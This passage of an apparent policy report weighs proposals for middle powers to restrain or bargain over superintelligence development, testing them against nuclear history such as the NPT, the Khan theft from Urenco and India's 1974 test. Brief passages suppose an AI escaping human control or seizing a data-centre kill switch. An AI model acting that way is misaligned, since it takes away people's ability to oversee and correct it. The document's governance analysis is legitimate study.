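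A general index can hide dangerous strengths. A model that is mediocre overall might be unusually good at biology or at finding software flaws, especially if its developer trained it on specialised data. Mistral Large 4 did best at programming, so its cyber abilities deserve particular attention. A smaller model can also be dangerous if criminals can run it on cheap hardware. The developer needs to test for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, since it can't withdraw the weights afterwards.

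The comparison with China could also change quickly. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, or agreed with Washington to limit them, a French or South Korean model might become the strongest open model. South Korea's frontier project aims to match China's best open models, so its decision whether to publish could matter far more than any middle-power release so far. The ministry could make dangerous-capability tests a condition of its investment.

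## Proposals for a middle-power coalition, tested against nuclear history

Testing institutes and national laws have changed only a few details of how the leading developers work. Some writers think middle powers would achieve more if they used their chips, equipment and customers to bargain as a group, but they disagree about what to ask for. Under one plan, the coalition would stop everyone from building superintelligence. Under another, it would help the United States build it before China does, in return for guarantees.

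### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have proposed the more drastic plan. It follows from their earlier analysis. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that the best AI systems will eventually do most AI research. In this model, the leader's advantage then keeps growing, and the race ends when one state dominates all the others, when humans lose control of the AI, or when a state that is falling behind attacks the leader while it still can. Clear information about rivals' progress makes such an attack more likely, because the state that is behind can see that it will lose if it waits.

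A middle power can do little about this alone, and the "Vassal's Wager" of backing one superpower would cost it its independence even if that superpower won safely. Conjecture and ControlAI conclude that most middle powers would be better off preventing anyone from building superintelligence, including their own allies. Their agreement would work in five steps:

1. Countries sign up, but the agreement takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then they can show that they are willing to act, without provoking a superpower or paying much.
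2. Members accept limits and inspections on their own AI work. They also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
3. Outsiders that cross agreed red lines in AI research face heavier and heavier penalties, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members act at once, which spreads any retaliation among them.
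4. In extreme cases members may claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that sufficiently dangerous AI research is equivalent to an armed attack.
5. As the coalition grows, staying outside becomes more expensive. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdouts would give in.

The population test is much harder to meet than the GDP test. These are rough shares for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates:

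| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The EU and Britain | 21% | 6% |
| The same, with Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% |
| The same, with India | 34% | 27% |

Without India, the rich democracies would need several very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. Three of those four helped found China's AI organisation, WAICO. India, the EU, Japan and South Korea all belong to the American-led Pax Silica, and Brookings finds that countries without a framework of their own still follow Washington's by default.

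The trade restrictions would also hurt the two superpowers unequally. China already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and American rules limit its access to foreign memory and AI chips. The United States would lose supplies it now gets freely. Based on the Armstrong race model, American developers might take fewer precautions if their lead shrank as a result, at least until the embargo stopped them. Members would also cut themselves off from American models, as Washington cut them off in June.

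The expected tipping point has a similar problem. If China joined, all the penalties would fall on the United States, but China would have to halt its own work first and trust the coalition to stop an American programme that already has most of the world's AI compute and could keep using it during an embargo.

The claim of self-defence is also unlikely to persuade many governments. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some states think it also covers an attack that is about to happen. Training a model does not easily fit either description. Article XII of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about superintelligence, also invokes self-defence, citing the scale and speed of the threat. A coalition could adopt this reading for its own members, but it would not bind the United States or China, and either could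 veto a Security Council resolution that endorsed it.

### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the same result but begins with the two superpowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains its draft treaty. The Conjecture and ControlAI plan could use MIRI's verification rules, so the two proposals differ mainly over who moves first.

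The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100-equivalent chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them to facilities open to inspection. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year.

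These limits would end every national model programme described so far. Falcon 180B, from 2023, used about four times the permitted compute. Mistral Large 4 used about 20 times as much if its cluster ran at 40% of full speed. According to MIRI's *Summary*, even a smaller French run would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by unanimous decision, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council could admit other states with particular influence over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. For a French or Japanese government, joining the agreement would mean giving up its own frontier ambitions and accepting rules that two other countries could change. In return, it would get a halt that binds both superpowers, which the Vassal's Wager does not offer.

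The superpowers would need middle powers to join as well. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key members because of their places in the chip supply chain. Under its proposal, newcomers would get access to shared computing for beneficial uses, and poorer countries would get help with the costs. Countries that refused to join would lose access to chips, and members would ban their AI services from members' markets.

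MIRI thinks inspectors could police the research ban partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But states have hidden programmes of that size before. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal for a European-led coalition, points out that the Soviet Union ran a biological-weapons network of about 40,000 people after signing a treaty against such weapons. Western intelligence learned the network's true scale only from defectors. Chip clusters are easier to find than researchers, so the compute limits look more enforceable than the research ban.

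Neither superpower seems close to accepting such a treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is absent and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as notifying each other before major training runs. In September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. That same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The declaration shows that some smaller states will take a public position without Washington, though signing a declaration is far easier than joining an embargo.

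### Why Leicht expects a coalition to fail

Leicht considers the Conjecture and ControlAI paper unusually honest about what it would take to control American AI from outside. Leicht also thinks governments will never adopt the paper's strategy, because it demands full commitment, has "no off-ramps", and offers large rewards to any member that defects.

South Korea, for example, would be clearly tempted to leave an embargo. If it joined and the United States then offered it an exemption, the Korean government could save the country's largest export industry by leaving. The United States would also be willing to pay more for Korean memory chips the more strictly other members kept the embargo.

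Washington could also threaten members one at a time. It did this to South Korea in the 1970s, when Seoul had arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for bombs. American officials warned that the deal endangered both the alliance and financing for Korean power reactors, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976. American pressure reduced a catastrophic risk in that case, but the same methods could break up a coalition that was trying to reduce one.

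Leicht's remaining objections concern domestic politics. Middle-power governments are short of money and worried about their standing, so advisers who ask them to use their influence on a global mission will lose credibility. American voters could see the plan as foreigners regulating their economy behind their backs, which would damage support for AI safety in the United States too. Leicht adds that foreign rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and AI now gets a lot of it.

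In an online discussion, a reader with similar objections told Alex Amadori that superpowers would accept enormous losses if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. Amadori agreed that this was reasonable and said it was why the coalition plan includes self-defence. Economic penalties might at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent.

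Amadori conceded that the first version had not dealt with American pressure on individual members to defect, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. These would make members more reliable but also give cautious governments another reason not to join. Amadori's more fundamental answer is that leaders must believe in the danger. A government that expects even a successful American superintelligence to end its independence would be hard to buy off. Amadori also thinks public-awareness campaigns could help, since most people do not know that companies are trying to build superintelligence.

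So far, governments have not acted as if they believed this. South Korea and the EU are spending billions on AI, and the United Arab Emirates gave up its AI ties with China to get American chips. A serious accident could change their minds, and the coalition plan would then be ready for them to sign. Without an accident, Leicht's prediction seems much more likely to come true.

### Resilience instead of leverage

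Leicht wants safety advocates to help middle powers cope with AI that others build. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have prepared badly, so those governments should invest in defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Since they cannot redesign American models, they have more reason to spend on protection, and other countries could use the results. European and East Asian states are already rearming, which gives them a budget and a political reason for this work.

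Leicht's economic argument concerns income and power moving to American AI companies. Washington could tax those companies and support workers who lost their jobs, but a European government might have no comparable income to redistribute. Leicht fears that such states could turn to desperate measures, including cutting off the chip supply. Helping them prosper would therefore make a crisis less likely. *The Race Worth Winning*, which Leicht wrote with Dean Ball for the Carnegie Endowment, gives similar advice about using imported AI well.

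This is a good programme against misuse and economic decline, but it does little about an American or Chinese system that escapes human control. Better hospital security, for example, would not protect the Netherlands from a hostile superintelligence. People who consider loss of control the main danger could accept everything Leicht says about the coalition's chances and still think a small chance of stopping development is worth pursuing. Leicht would probably reply that failed attempts also damage the work that could succeed.

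Leicht also estimates that allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and some 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips to build a frontier model themselves. Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay, and expects Washington to obstruct the project. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that allies first pool their supply-chain positions to bargain for access to American models. *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes this kind of strategy as seeking indispensability instead of autonomy. Allies would be asking Washington for something American companies want to sell anyway, so the strategy is far more realistic than an embargo meant to shut down those companies' research.

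### Forethought's bargain with the United States

Forethought's plan assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, but that the United States needs allies to be sure of beating China. It advises middle powers to support American AI with chips, data centres and diplomacy. In return, they should get frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. It does not advise them to build frontier models themselves.

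According to Forethought, to make Washington keep its promises, middle powers would need a credible option of siding with China and, much later, "kill switches" for American data centres. Forethought also wants them to keep nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. Only Britain and France have such forces, and Britain's is a poor source of leverage over the United States because its submarines carry missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy.

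In the plan's second stage, middle powers would press for a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States or China crush them. They could begin now by asking to see the written specifications for AI used in the American government, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) independently suggests writing other countries' sovereignty into model specifications as one way the United States could reassure rivals.

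Forethought acknowledges that this would be hard to guarantee. The United States could retrain the AI, replace it or bomb the computers running it. A binding promise would therefore require Americans to give an AI permanent political and military power. Checking the promise would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting a training run. A partial version could still help. If American military AI had rules against attacking allies, a future president would need time and many people's cooperation to remove them.

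The plan's effect on racing is mixed. It adds no developer, and the extra chips could widen the American lead, which in the Armstrong model allows the leader to be more careful. But real companies might use the extra compute to go faster, and China would see American allies helping to defeat it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state expecting a rival to gain a decisive military advantage has a strong reason to fight before that happens.

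Middle powers would also gain a stake in continued rivalry between the United States and China. Their support is valuable because Washington fears losing to Beijing, so an agreement between the superpowers would weaken the middle powers' bargaining position. If middle powers carried out their threat to supply China, they would narrow the gap between the two superpowers and probably make both less careful.

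Countries might race less intensely if there were reliable limits on how the winner could use its AI, because losing would be less terrible. The limits would have to protect China as well as American allies, or China would keep its main reason for racing.

### Ireland and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Small states have helped to restrict a dangerous technology before. In 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to study how to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. He withdrew the proposal when support was too weak, then returned with new versions. In 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution under which nuclear states would not give others the weapons or the knowledge to make them, and other states would not acquire them.

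The resolution was not binding. The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing over whether NATO allies could share control of nuclear weapons, and presented identical treaty drafts only in 1967. Other states obtained additions, including access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, by which time France and China had tested bombs.

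Ireland supplied a workable text and kept bringing it back until the superpowers found it useful. It had no nuclear industry to withhold and threatened nobody. Finland and Norway could do something similar with their declaration on AI, as could Britain with its proposed Manchester Compact.

However, the NPT required much less of the superpowers than an AI halt would. They already had bombs, and the treaty mainly stopped other countries from getting them. An agreement against superintelligence would stop the United States and China from building something they do not yet have and badly want. A closer equivalent to the NPT would be a rule that let American and Chinese companies continue but kept everyone else out. Both superpowers might like that, but middle powers would be giving up their own chance to compete while the two superpowers kept racing.

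Twelve years was also a long time to wait, even for nuclear weapons. AI developers could train many generations of models in that time.

The 2017 treaty banning all nuclear weapons is a closer match for the Conjecture and ControlAI plan. Ireland was again one of the leading sponsors, and 122 countries adopted the treaty over the objections of the nuclear powers. It took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither have Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, which rely on American protection. An AI coalition would need those three countries more than almost any others. The treaty has no trade penalties, so it doesn't show whether an embargo would work, but it shows how reluctant American allies are to join a security treaty that the United States opposes.

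Nuclear and AI agreements also differ in how many failures they can tolerate. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it and North Korea withdrew. Four exceptions in half a century is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a single exception would be too many. The NPT's record is more encouraging for AI dangers that grow with the number of developers, such as misuse.

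### The theft from Urenco's Dutch partner

In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to jointly develop gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Their company, Urenco, gave the three middle powers an alternative to American nuclear fuel, so it resembles the joint AI laboratories that some Europeans now want.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner in 1972. Two years later the company had him translate secret German design documents, a job that gave him 16 days in a sensitive part of the plant at Almelo. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which firms sold the parts. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

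Urenco was a legitimate civilian project, and none of its three owners wanted to help Pakistan build a bomb. The leak came through a contractor's employee who had a plausible reason to see the documents. A joint European AI laboratory would also have contractors, staff from many countries, and governments that each wanted access. It would need the security of a frontier company even if its models lagged behind. Data centres in Abu Dhabi or elsewhere that hold an American company's weights need the same level of security.

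Dutch authorities had become suspicious of Khan before he left for Pakistan. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked them not to arrest Khan because it wanted to follow his activities. A middle power's security can therefore fail partly because the country defers to a stronger ally.

A stolen AI model would spread much faster than centrifuges did. Pakistan had to buy parts, build factories and train workers, which took years and gave other governments time to respond. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Anyone with the stolen weights and suitable chips could run the model within days.

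On the other hand, stolen weights lose their value sooner than stolen centrifuge designs. Iran was still using descendants of an early Dutch centrifuge in the 2020s, whereas a stolen model may be well behind the frontier within a year. Training methods stay useful for longer, so stealing research ideas is closer to Khan's theft of centrifuge designs. If the superpowers paused AI development, even old weights would keep their value, and security would matter more.

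### India's test and the suppliers' group

Canada agreed in the 1950s to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked that it did. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian equipment for an explosion. In May 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

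Canada suspended its assistance within days and ended it in 1976, but it could not take back the reactor, the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learned. The reactor ran until 2010. Canada had supplied most of what India needed before establishing whether the two governments agreed on what "peaceful" meant.

The test persuaded nuclear suppliers to coordinate. Canada, France, Japan, Britain, West Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union began meeting in London in 1975, and their Nuclear Suppliers Group published common export rules in 1978. A buyer that disliked one country's conditions could no longer rely on another supplier to waive them. The group now has 48 members, including China.

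Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese suppliers could likewise agree on conditions for selling AI hardware. They might require buyers to report where large chip clusters are, or to let independent testers examine the models trained on them. Canada's experience suggests that they should write inspections into the contract before delivery and define terms such as "safe" and "civilian" exactly, since buyers will interpret vague ones in their own favour.

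AI suppliers would have one advantage over Canada. AI chips wear out and become obsolete within years, so buyers need replacements. A supplier that learned of a violation could refuse the next order, and the buyer's position would gradually worsen.

The bigger difference is that the nuclear suppliers included both superpowers and mostly restricted weaker countries, while an AI group of middle powers would be restricting the United States, its most powerful customer and protector. Even with both superpowers as members, the nuclear group made exceptions when a strong state wanted them. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from its requirement for full inspections, although India had never signed the NPT and had tested more bombs in 1998. An AI suppliers' group that included the United States would probably work well against smaller or less favoured countries but poorly against American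 companies.

### Could the threats themselves cause a war?

An allied chip embargo would be unlikely to make the United States attack the Netherlands or South Korea. Washington has many easier ways to retaliate, such as imposing tariffs or withholding cloud services and military support. But weakening those alliances could encourage another country to attack. Taiwan would be in the most danger, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and depends on the United States for weapons. If it cut off American companies, it could lose American protection when its factories mattered most.

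China is more likely to respond to an embargo with force. In 1941 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan's leaders had to choose between giving up their conquests in China and seizing oil elsewhere before their reserves ran out, and they chose war. A cut-off of chips would create less urgency, because existing chips keep working and China makes some of its own. Taiwan's factories depend on foreign machines, materials and expertise, so capturing them would also be less useful than capturing an oil field. The danger would rise if Chinese leaders believed that a few months' delay would leave them permanently at America's mercy.

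Sabotage is riskier than an embargo. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states threaten to disable one another's dangerous AI projects, mainly with cyberattacks, to deter any state from seeking a monopoly on power. The European-led plan in *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* would extend this deterrence to smaller states. Most frontier compute would be in a few shared facilities that members could shut down, and governments would announce in advance what would make them intervene.

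Clear warnings would reduce the chance of a misunderstanding, but not remove it. A missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas governments could disagree for months about whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. A cyberattack on a data centre might look like the start of a wider attack, or come from a third country that wanted to provoke a conflict. If laggards do tend to strike when they see that they are running out of time, better monitoring would have to come with an agreement that gave them another way to stop the leader.

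Forethought's proposed kill switches would be hard to keep stable. American officials would have a strong reason to look for a way to disable them secretly, and an ally that suspected them of doing so might use its switch before losing it. Criminals, another government, or the AI itself might also gain control of one.

MIRI's treaty would also permit targeted cyber and military action, though only in emergencies or after other methods had failed. States would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the damage and stop when the dangerous work stopped. The Executive Council would review each action, but it acts unanimously, so the United States and China could each block a judgment against itself. Middle powers that stayed outside the treaty would be much more likely to face enforcement than to carry it out.

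*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. It also warns that a prolonged war could end cooperation and make both sides more eager for advanced AI. So if enforcement led to fighting, it could restart the AI race.

MIRI presents other states' repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a useful precedent. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. The sabotage probably delayed the programme, but it did not settle the dispute. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In the larger war that began in February 2026, Iran attacked data centres in two countries that had not started the war.
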